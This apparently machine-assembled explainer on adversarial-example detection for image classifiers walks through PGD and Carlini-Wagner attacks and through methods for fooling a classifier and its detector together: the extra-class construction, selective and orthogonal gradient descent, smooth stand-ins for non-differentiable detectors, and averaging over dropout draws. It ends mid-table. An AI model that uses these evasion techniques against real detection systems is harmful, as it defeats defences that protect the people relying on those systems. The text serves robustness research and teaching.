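# Detecting adversarial inputs: how statistical and reconstruction-based detectors fare against optimisation attacks, and how their decisions can be explained

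## What is a detector of adversarial inputs, and who attacks it?

Adversarial example detection is a branch of machine-learning security that aims to recognise inputs somebody has altered to make a neural network err, and to reject them before anyone acts on the network's output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. These are functions that take the pixel values of an image $x$ and return one number, called a logit, for each class, such as "frog" or "truck". The logits are written $Z(x)$, and the class with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. A final operation, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people treat as probabilities. For example, the softmax turns logits of 5, 2 and 1 into about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

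An adversarial example is a natural input plus a small change that makes a classifier's answer wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), an early report of the effect in deep networks, Christian Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well could fail on images indistinguishable from regular ones. They guessed that such images lie close to virtually every test image but are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case", which distinguishes them from random noise of the same size.

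### How small is small?

A digital image stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. An attacker might change a grey image of four pixels from 120, 64, 200 and 31 to 128, 56, 208 and 31. The L-infinity norm of the change is the largest single difference, here 8/255, or about 0.031. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, here $\sqrt{8^2+8^2+8^2}/255$, or about 0.054.

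An L-infinity budget of 8/255, the usual one for small colour photographs, lets every value in the image change by up to 8 levels at once, so a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. An L2 budget instead limits the combined size of the changes. Turning a single greyscale pixel from black to white gives an L2 distance of 1.0, whereas shifting all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image by 8 levels gives about 1.74.

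Neither norm measures what people see, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledged when they adopted them in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Researchers usually assume that a person would still name the altered image correctly, and mostly people do. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested a handful of people and GPT-4 on 2,629 images that its best network got wrong under attack. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, and the study classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid. A fixed budget is therefore a convention, and some of the errors it produces are not really the network's fault.

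Three datasets recur throughout this literature. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Why reject instead of classify?

The obvious remedy is a classifier that also labels altered images correctly. The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels of the attacked images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it on CIFAR-10 to train a network that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 45.8% under the paper's hardest direct attack with a budget of 8/255. Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026)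 reviewed the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard where the most robust CIFAR-10 entry at the same budget classifies 75.28% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% of clean images. For the 96 models at that setting that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, clean accuracy was on average 7.59 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write that researchers began trying to detect and refuse altered images because no defence classified them correctly. A system that can refuse an input only has to recognise that something is wrong with the picture, not that it shows a frog. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, notes that researchers largely considered detection the easier task, but in his view it is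 nearly as hard as classification.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$ (or falls below it, if low scores are suspicious). In a statistical detector, the score measures how unusual the input or the network's response to it is compared with natural data. A reconstruction-based detector rebuilds the image with a generative model or an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and restore its input) and computes the score by comparing the image with the copy.

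The choice of threshold trades missed adversarial inputs against rejected natural ones. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of natural inputs that it rejects. The scores below are invented examples for four natural and four adversarial images.

| Image | Score | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.25 |
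|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.90 | reject | reject | reject |
| Adversarial | 0.70 | reject | reject | reject |
| Natural | 0.60 | accept | reject | reject |
| Adversarial | 0.55 | accept | reject | reject |
| Natural | 0.35 | accept | accept | reject |
| Adversarial | 0.30 | accept | accept | reject |
| Natural | 0.20 | accept | accept | accept |
| Natural | 0.10 | accept | accept | accept |
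| **True positive rate** | | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| **False positive rate** | | 0% | 25% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen natural one. The images in the table form 16 pairs of one adversarial and one natural image, and the adversarial image scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

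The AUROC does not depend on any one threshold, so it suits comparisons between detectors, and many recent papers, including *GraphRectify* (2026), use it as the main measure. But it does not show what a user of the system would experience. For their 2017 survey, Carlini and Wagner retrained one published detector on CIFAR-10, and their best version had a true positive rate of 81% at a false positive rate of 28%. Given 1,000 natural images and ten adversarial ones, it would reject about eight of the adversarial images and 280 of the natural ones.

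### Two basic attacks

Both standard attacks exploit the differentiability of neural networks, which holds almost everywhere. The procedure that computes how the weights should change in training can also compute how each pixel should change, so the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, searches for the most damaging change to an input within a fixed budget. Let $L(x,y)$ be a loss that is large when the classifier does badly on input $x$ with correct label $y$. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to $y$. With an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, the attack runs as follows.

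1. Start from a random point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which shows whether raising that value would raise the loss or lower it.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget, or the valid range of brightness, back to the nearest permitted value.
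5. Repeat from the second step.

In symbols, with $\mathrm{Proj}$ for the clipping,

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big).$$

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, all on the 0–255 scale. A pixel value of 120 might start at 123, then go to 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, but clipping brings it back to 128, the highest value the budget allows. Taking more steps made the attack stronger. A single large step, known as the fast gradient sign method, left their network with 56.1% accuracy, seven PGD steps left 50.0%, and twenty left 45.8%. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than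 PGD, though their experiments don't rule out an image with a higher loss that gradients would not find.

The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem round: it fixes the wrong answer and looks for the smallest change that produces it. In the L2 version, the attacker picks a target class $t$ and minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

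The first term is the squared distance from the original image. The second compares the target class's logit with the highest logit among the other classes. If the target's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 6, the loss $\ell$ is 2, and the optimiser can reduce it by closing the gap. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss reaches its minimum as soon as the two logits are equal, so the result is an image that the classifier only just assigns to the wrong class. With $\kappa = 5$, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher than any other. Carlini and Wagner call the result a high-confidence adversarial example.

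The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore chose $c$ by a binary search of 20 rounds, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they wrote the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which always stays in that range, and optimised over $w$. They then rounded every value to a whole number on the 0–255 scale, because image files store pixel values in that form.

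The attack's loss uses logits rather than probabilities because the softmax is nearly flat wherever the classifier is confident. With two classes, if the target's logit trails by 14, its probability is about 0.0000008, and raising the logit by 1 only raises the probability to about 0.000002. Near the decision boundary, the same increase changes the probability much more. Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient of one probability-based loss and found an average of $2^{-20}$ at the natural image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial one, a ratio of about half a million. No single value of $c$ can balance such a loss against the distance, because a value large enough to start the search makes the later steps far too greedy. The logits, by contrast, change almost linearly along the path between the two images.

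On 1,000 MNIST cases with random targets, the margin loss succeeded 44% of the time when computed from probabilities and 100% of the time when computed from logits. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its mean L2 distance was 4.35, against 3.47 for the margin loss on logits. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found a smaller gap in the same direction. On a CIFAR-10 network without regularisation, success fell from 100% to 88.62% when the loss went through the softmax. This is a problem for anyone judging a defence, because a poorly chosen loss makes even an undefended network look partly robust.

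The PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks both remain in use. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes them among the five attack families in its tests.

### What the attacker knows

Neither attack, as described so far, accounts for a detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguished three kinds of attacker by how much each knows about the detector.

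The zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but doesn't know that a detector exists, and runs an attack such as the ones above. The perfect-knowledge attacker has both the classifier and the detector, including their parameters, and tries to get past both. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

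These terms are easy to confuse with the more general terms "white-box", "black-box" and "gray-box". In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, "black-box" when the attacker has minimal or no knowledge, and "gray-box" when the attacker's knowledge is in between. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector. This matters because a "white-box" result in a paper on detection may mean that the attacker could see the classifier but not the detector.

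The limited-knowledge attacker relies on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. The attacker trains a substitute, attacks it with full access, and submits the result to the real system. Carlini and Wagner split a training set in half and trained one network on each half. Examples made for the first network fooled the second 98% of the time, at a mean L2 distance of 5.1, whereas direct attacks on an undefended MNIST network needed only 2.05. High-confidence examples transfer better. Between two copies of one detector, raising the confidence increased the success rate from 84% to 98%, but also increased distortion by 28%.

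Transfer also depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD, and the direct attack reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the attack on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy was trained only on natural images, which is only slightly below the network's accuracy on clean images.

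An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, so the limited-knowledge attacker can mount one too. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They consider the loss function, which the attacker optimises, the key component of such an attack. Against a detector, the natural choice is to add the detector's score to the loss, as the PGD test in *USAD* (2026) does with a current statistical detector. According to *Learning to Verify* (2026), this is worth doing because a detector that appears effective against fixed attacks may still fail once its own score is part of the loss.

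## How can one attack fool the classifier and the detector together?

An attacker who knows about the detector needs an altered image that stays within the budget, gets the wrong label from the classifier and gets past the detector. Let $t$ be the wrong label the attacker wants, and let $g(x)=s(x)-\tau$ be the amount by which the detector's score exceeds its threshold. The detector accepts $x$ if $g(x)<0$ and rejects it if $g(x)>0$.

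An attacker who only has to fool a classifier can treat either the small change or the wrong label as the goal, and the other as the constraint. The Carlini–Wagner attack starts from the search for the smallest change that makes the classifier output the wrong label $t$. The label constraint is hard to enforce because no simple formula describes the set of images that a neural network labels "truck", so an optimiser can't easily move an image back into that set. PGD instead optimises the classifier's loss and limits the change to a fixed budget, which it can enforce by clipping any image that exceeds it.

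Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that this swap is not enough once there is a detector, because the condition $g(x')<0$ is as non-linear as the condition on the label. The attacker can make one of them the goal, but the other remains a constraint that clipping cannot enforce.

### A weighted sum of two losses

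The usual remedy is to turn both conditions into penalties and add them. The attacker minimises

$$L(x',t)+\lambda\, g(x')$$

within the budget, where $L(x',t)$ is small when the classifier answers $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the detector. PGD then follows the gradient of the sum.

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) tried an attack of this kind on their own detector, a small network that branches off a hidden layer of the classifier and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. They trained it on equal numbers of natural and adversarial images while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was over 80% for every standard attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

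Their joint attack takes the sign of each network's gradient and moves every pixel value by

$$\alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_{\text{cls}})+\sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla J_{\text{det}})\big],$$

where $J_{\text{cls}}$ and $J_{\text{det}}$ are the losses of the classifier and the detector, both of which the attacker wants to raise. They used $\alpha=0.25$ on the 0–255 scale. With $\sigma=0.3$, a pixel value moves by 0.25 levels where the two signs agree, and by only 0.1 levels, in the classifier's direction, where they disagree.

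With a budget of a single brightness level, setting $\sigma$ to 0.3 or 0.4 brought the detector's accuracy close to chance while keeping the classifier's below 30%. Metzen and colleagues then trained a second detector on fresh attacks with random values of $\sigma$, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every $\sigma$ they tried. This is an improvement, but chance is 50%, and they tested the second detector only against the kind of attack it had trained on. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) develops this idea into a game in which the attacker adjusts the image and the defender adjusts the detector's parameters.

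One of the two faults Bryniarski and colleagues find in the weighted sum is that $\lambda$ has to suit the whole search. At the start, the classifier assigns the right label with high confidence. By the end, it may already output $t$ while the detector still rejects the image. A weight that works at one stage may fail at the other, so the attacker may have to retune it during the search. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector based on density estimates, they avoided this by fooling the classifier first and then the detector, with a separate constant for each phase.

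The other fault is scaling. If one gradient is a thousand times longer than the other, their sum points almost exactly along the longer one, and the search makes no progress on the condition with the shorter gradient. This happens easily with a detector that outputs a probability, because the probability is nearly flat wherever the detector is certain, as a softmax is when a classifier is confident.

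Not every detector is so sensitive to the weight. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector based on inconsistencies between layers and reports attacks with $\lambda$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With the false positive rate at 5%, robust accuracy (the share of images that the system labels correctly or, if altered, rejects) was between 20.72% and 23.39%. The attack worked about equally well at all three weights, though they span only a fourfold range.

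### Treating the detector as an extra class

Carlini and Wagner had earlier found a way to combine the two networks without a separate $\lambda$. They developed it to attack a detector that Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) proposed in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*. That detector is a separate network that classifies the image itself as natural or adversarial, with a claimed accuracy of over 99%.

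Gong and colleagues also claimed that their detector withstood a "second-round" attack. They took images that already fooled the classifier and altered them again using the detector's gradient, but the detector still rejected all of them. It also rejected nearly all natural images altered in the same way. However, they attacked only one network in each round and did not search for an image that would fool both. The detector had probably learned to recognise the traces of a gradient-sign step, and the second round added another such step.

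Their other results support this reading. They trained a detector on CIFAR-10 images altered with a budget of 0.03 (on the 0–1 scale). It recognised 99.97% of new images altered with the same budget, but only 0.3% of those altered with a budget of 0.01. A detector trained on images from the fast gradient sign method also did poorly on images from an attack that changes one pixel at a time.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector for MNIST and trained it on examples from their own, stronger attack. The detector then recognised 98% of new examples from an attacker who didn't know about it. On CIFAR-10, it had a false positive rate of 40% at a true positive rate of 70%.

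To fool both networks at once, they built a single function with one more class than the classifier. Let $Z_F(x)$ be the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. The combined function is

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\[2pt] (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1.\end{cases}$$

Class $N+1$ means "adversarial". Suppose the classifier's logits are 5, 2 and 1. If the detector rejects the image with $Z_D=0.4$, the extra class scores $1.4\times5=7$ and wins. If the detector accepts it with $Z_D=-0.4$, the extra class scores $0.6\times5=3$, and the first class wins as it would without a detector. This construction only works when the largest logit is positive. If the largest were −2, a detector logit of 0.4 would give the extra class $1.4\times(-2)=-2.8$, and it would lose even though the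 detector rejects the image. Adding a large enough constant to every logit fixes this without changing the classifier's answer.

The attacker now runs the Carlini–Wagner attack on $G$ as if it were an ordinary network. The margin loss now counts the "adversarial" class among the target's rivals. If the target already leads the ordinary classes but the detector rejects the image, the remaining gap is

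$$(Z_D+1)\,Z_t-Z_t=Z_D\,Z_t,$$

where $Z_t$ is the target's logit. The optimiser therefore has to bring the detector's logit down to zero. If the detector accepts the image but another class leads the target, the loss is the ordinary margin between those two classes. With the confidence setting $\kappa=0$, the loss stops falling once both conditions hold.

The product in the last line of $G$ also keeps the extra score in the same range as the other logits. Carlini and Wagner made $G$ mostly linear for the same reason that their attack uses logits rather than probabilities.

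The attack succeeded every time against Gong and colleagues' detector on MNIST. The mean L2 distortion was 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner put this increase at about 10%. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%. Gong and colleagues' experiment had shown only that their second-round attack couldn't disguise an adversarial image from the detector, though they had concluded that doing so was difficult.

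The same function also defeated Metzen and colleagues' detector. The mean L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals. Carlini and Wagner trained this detector in the same way as Gong's, on examples prepared in advance, so their result doesn't cover the version that Metzen and colleagues had hardened against joint attacks.

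### Perturbation waste

Even with well-scaled gradients, a weighted sum can be lowest for the wrong image. Suppose an attack could reach any of the three images below within its budget. In this invented example, the classifier loss is the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit, so it is negative when the classifier predicts $t$.

| Image | Classifier loss $L$ | Detector score $g$ | Outcome | $L+0.1g$ | $L+0.2g$ |
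|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −6.0 | Accepted, but not labelled $t$ | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.1 | Accepted and labelled $t$ | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| C | −1.0 | 3.0 | Labelled $t$, but rejected | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Only B is useful to the attacker. The weighted sum is lowest for C when $\lambda=0.1$ and for A when $\lambda=0.2$. No value of $\lambda$ makes it lowest for B, because A has a lower sum than B when $\lambda$ is above about 0.12, and C has a lower sum than B when $\lambda$ is below about 0.26.

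Bryniarski and colleagues call this *perturbation waste*, where an image satisfies one condition by a wide margin but still fails the other. The detector rates image A as far more natural than necessary, and the attacker would have done better to use some of that perturbation budget to fool the classifier. Exceeding a condition does not lower the loss further if the loss stops falling as soon as the condition holds, as the margin loss on $G$ does when $\kappa=0$.

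*Selective gradient descent* deals with waste by working on one network at a time. At each step, the attacker checks the classifier's answer and follows

$$\begin{cases}\nabla L(x,t) & \text{if the classifier does not answer } t\\ \nabla g(x) & \text{if it does}\end{cases}$$

downhill, then clips the image back into the budget as in PGD. At image A the next step would lower the classifier loss, however comfortable the detector score, and at image C it would lower the detector score. The attacker never adds the two gradients, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune, and it doesn't matter if one gradient is much longer than the other.

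Alternating between the two networks can also fail, because their gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. A change that raises the classifier's score for class $t$ may also make the detector more likely to flag the image. Each step on one network then undoes the previous step on the other, and the search can go back and forth without finding an image that fools both.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

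*Orthogonal gradient descent* keeps the alternation but removes the part of each step that would affect the other network. When the attacker works on the classifier, the direction is

$$\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g,$$

which is the classifier's gradient minus its component along the detector's gradient. What remains is at right angles to the detector's gradient, so a small step along it leaves the detector score almost unchanged. When the attacker works on the detector, the two gradients change places in the formula.

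Suppose an image has only two pixels, the classifier's gradient is $\nabla L=(2,1)$, and the detector's gradient is $\nabla g=(-1,1)$. Each step subtracts $\alpha$ times a chosen direction from the image. To first order, this changes each function by $-\alpha$ times the dot product of its gradient with that direction.

A step that uses only the classifier's gradient, $(2,1)$, lowers the classifier loss by $\alpha(2\cdot2+1\cdot1)=5\alpha$. It also raises the detector score by $\alpha$, because the dot product of $(2,1)$ with the detector's gradient is −1.

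For the orthogonal step, the attacker divides that dot product by the squared length of the detector's gradient, which is 2, and gets −0.5. The direction is then

$$(2,1)-(-0.5)(-1,1)=(1.5,\,1.5).$$

This step lowers the classifier loss by $\alpha(2\cdot1.5+1\cdot1.5)=4.5\alpha$, a tenth less than a step that ignored the detector would. The detector score doesn't change, because $-1\cdot1.5+1\cdot1.5=0$.

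Once the classifier predicts $t$, the same calculation gives the detector direction $(-0.6,\,1.2)$. A step in this direction lowers the detector score by $1.8\alpha$ without changing the classifier loss, whereas a plain detector step would lower the score by $2\alpha$ but raise the classifier loss by $\alpha$.

The projection in the paper's printed formula appears to be the wrong way round, which matters to anyone implementing the attack from it. In the usual notation, the formula takes the component of the *detector's* gradient along the classifier's gradient and subtracts it from the classifier's gradient. In the example this gives $(2,1)+0.2\,(2,1)=(2.4,\,1.2)$, which is a longer version of the plain step and raises the detector score by $1.2\alpha$. The paper's text describes the result as orthogonal to the detector's gradient, so the version above is clearly the intended one. *Fortify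 the Guardian, Not the Treasure* reproduces the formula in the same order.

The guarantee holds only for small steps, because both functions curve. Clipping to the budget can also turn the direction away from the right angle. If the two gradients are exactly opposite, nothing remains after the subtraction and the search stops. But an image has thousands of pixel values, so there are usually other directions to move in, which makes the method practical.

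### Four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tried these attacks on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. They assumed a perfect-knowledge attacker and chose a random wrong class as the target for each image, which is harder than causing just any error.

The honeypot defence is designed to trap attackers. During training, its developers plant small patterns that push the classifier towards particular classes (in the CIFAR-10 version, five sets of random 3×3 squares per class). An attack that follows the gradient tends to arrive at these patterns. The detector stores the average hidden-layer response to each pattern and rejects an image whose response points in a similar direction. Against the fast gradient sign method, the detector had an AUROC of 0.994.

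Dense-layer analysis records the responses of the classifier's fully connected layers and trains a second network on them to tell responses to natural inputs from responses to adversarial ones. It resembles Metzen and colleagues' detector but uses different layers.

The sensitivity inconsistency detector runs the image through two networks, one of which first applies a wavelet transform. Its developers expected adversarial images to lie near sharply curved decision boundaries, where a slight shift of the boundary changes the label. The two networks should then disagree more about adversarial images than about natural ones, so the detector uses the difference between their outputs to detect attacks.

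The fourth detector uses a method from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It collects statistics on how the difference between one pair of neighbouring pixels relates to the difference between the next pair, because adversarial changes disturb these patterns. Its developers argued that small images contain too few pixels for reliable statistics, so Bryniarski and colleagues attacked this detector on ImageNet and the other three on CIFAR-10.

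The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled $t$ and the detector accepted. Budgets are in the L-infinity norm on the 0–1 scale, where 0.031 is about 8/255. "Claimed" is the success rate that Bryniarski and colleagues take from each detector's original evaluation, which used weaker attacks. "FPR" is the false positive rate at which they set the threshold. In cells with two figures, the first is for the orthogonal attack and the second is for the selective attack.

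| Detector | Claimed | Budget 0.01, FPR 5% | Budget 0.01, FPR 50% | Budget 0.031, FPR 5% | Budget 0.031, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% / 99.8% | 93% / 50.5% | 100% / 99.6% | 92% / 62.8% |
| Dense-layer analysis | at most 13% | 37.4% / 83% | 16.3% / 44.1% | 100% / 100% | 71.8% / 86.5% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% / 91.1% | 76.6% / 49.1% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 88.6% |
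| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 54% | 100% | 62% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget and a false positive rate of 5%, at least one of the attacks succeeded on every image against every detector. The paper's headline claim, that the attack reduces accuracy to 0% with a 0% detection rate, is true at this setting but not throughout the table. With a budget of 0.01, the best attack on dense-layer analysis failed 17% of the time.

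A false positive rate of 50% makes evasion harder, but a system that rejects half of all natural images is of little use. The paper's text reports a success rate against honeypots above 99.9% even at that rate, but its table gives 92–93%, which is still far above the claimed 2%.

The selective attack is sometimes stronger than the orthogonal one. Against dense-layer analysis with the smaller budget, it succeeded more than twice as often. Each attack took only a few minutes on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics processor, so evaluators have little reason to run just one.

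For honeypots and dense-layer analysis, Bryniarski and colleagues sent the altered images to the detectors' developers, who confirmed that the images evaded detection. The steganalysis detector's developers supplied MATLAB code that was hard to use, so Bryniarski and colleagues re-implemented the detector and replaced its ensemble of classifiers with a three-layer neural network. The steganalysis result is therefore stronger evidence about the pixel statistics than about the exact system the developers published.

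Both attacks are general tools, but Bryniarski and colleagues discourage researchers from applying them blindly to new detectors. Tramèr and colleagues had already shown why when they circumvented thirteen defences whose developers had reported that their own adaptive attacks failed. A failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong loss or that the gradients were useless.

### When the detector gives no usable gradient

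The steganalysis detector presents that difficulty because it relies on counts. It subtracts each pixel value from the one before, rounds the differences to whole numbers, and counts how often each difference follows another. For example, four neighbouring pixels with values 120, 121, 121 and 119 give differences of −1, 0 and 2, so 0 follows −1 once and 2 follows 0 once. Changing a pixel value by 0.1 usually leaves the rounded differences, and therefore the counts, unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction in which to change the pixels.

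Bryniarski and colleagues replaced each count with a quantity that varies smoothly. For a difference of $k$, they add up the unrounded differences that fall between $k$ and $k+1$, then divide by $k$. Suppose two differences, 2.0 and 2.4, fall into the group for $k=2$. The true count is 2, and the smooth version is $(2.0+2.4)/2=2.2$. Raising the second difference to 2.5 leaves the count at 2 but moves the smooth version to 2.25, which gives the optimiser a gradient to follow. The printed formula divides by zero when $k=0$, so that case needs a separate rule.

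*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a more general method, backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real detector to compute its score, but replaces any component that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For example, if the detector rounds 120.4 to 120, the attacker computes the gradient as if the value had passed through unchanged. The resulting gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction, because the attacker can check every candidate image against the real detector.

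*A Few Large Shifts* applies this method to a step that converts raw scores into their rank among reference scores. The rank changes only when the raw score passes a reference score. The paper also runs SimBA, an attack that uses no gradients, to check whether poor gradients were hiding a weakness.

A detector that makes random choices each time it runs is harder to fool, because an image that fools it once may fail the next time. Attackers usually know how the detector makes these choices but can't predict them, so they need an image that works for nearly all of them.

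Carlini and Wagner faced this with a detector that measures how much a network's answers vary when random neurons switch off, a technique known as dropout. They first tried a version of $G$, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They blamed scaling, because this detector computes its score from probabilities rather than logits. They then dropped $G$, drew $K$ random settings of the network, fixed each one, and added up the usual margin losses:

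$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x'),$$

where $Z_j$ gives the logits under the $j$-th setting. Dividing by $K$ would turn the sum into an average without changing which image minimises it. The sum reaches its minimum only if the target class wins under all $K$ settings, and with enough of them the target will probably win under a new one too. The network's answers then hardly vary, so the detector sees nothing unusual. On MNIST, this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

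## Do adversarial images differ statistically from natural ones?

The dropout detector is one of four early detectors that assume that altering an image to fool a classifier also makes the image statistically unusual. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued for this assumption in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. A classifier learns an approximation of the distribution that its training images came from, and it does well on new images from that distribution. If adversarial images came from the same distribution, the classifier would label them correctly. Because it mislabels them, the paper concludes that they must come from a different distribution.

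A wrong label doesn't show that an image is unnatural, because even a good classifier mislabels some natural images. The distributions of adversarial and natural images can also differ so slightly that a test needs an impractical number of images to detect the difference. A defender needs a difference that is detectable in a few images and that an attacker can't easily remove.

Carlini and Wagner tested all four detectors. They first ran their own L2 attack without using any knowledge of the detector, then looked for ways to evade any detector that caught it. The distortions below are mean L2 distances. Fooling an undefended MNIST network takes a distortion of 2.05, a typical change of about 19 brightness levels per pixel.

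### Comparing two sets of images

Grosse and colleagues' test compares a set of suspect images with a set of natural ones. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images are. Their choice, the Gaussian kernel, can be written $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/\sigma^2)$. It equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth $\sigma$. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

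$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2\,E[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are natural images and $y$ and $y'$ are suspect ones. If the average similarity is 0.80 among the natural images, 0.78 among the suspects and 0.70 across the two sets, the result is $0.80+0.78-1.40=0.18$. If both sets come from the same distribution, the true value is zero.

Even two sets of natural images differ a little by chance, so the defender uses a permutation test to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

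1. Compute the MMD between the two sets and call it $a$.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, deal them into two new sets of the original sizes, and compute the MMD between these. Call it $b$.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $b$ is at least as large as $a$.
4. If the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05, conclude that the two sets come from different distributions.

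Carlini and Wagner write that the test rejects when $a$ is *smaller* than $b$, which is backwards, but their rule for the p-value is right.

Suppose each image were a single number, with natural images 1, 2 and 3 and suspects 7, 8 and 9. There are 20 ways to split six numbers into two labelled sets of three. Only the original split and the same split with the sets swapped put them this far apart, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. The test therefore can't reject at the 0.05 level, even though the sets don't overlap. With four numbers on each side (1 to 4 and 7 to 10), there are 70 splits and the p-value falls to about 0.03.

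The test judges sets of images because a single image gives very little information about the distribution it came from. A rejection applies to the whole set, so it can alert the defender to an attack but can't identify which images were altered and should be refused. Grosse and colleagues called this the main limitation of their test.

They claimed that 50 adversarial inputs were usually enough to detect an attack. They counted an attack as confidently detected if the test rejected in all 200 random repetitions. On MNIST this took 10 images from an attack on a support vector machine (an older, linear kind of classifier), 50 from the fast gradient sign method, and 100 from the saliency-map attack, which changes only the pixels that most influence the answer. For an attack on a decision tree, which changes about one pixel, even 500 images were not enough.

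The measured distances suggest why. Each value in the table compares sets of 1,000 altered images with the original training data.

| Change to the MNIST images | MMD |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105 |
| Decision-tree attack (about 1 pixel) | 0.100 |
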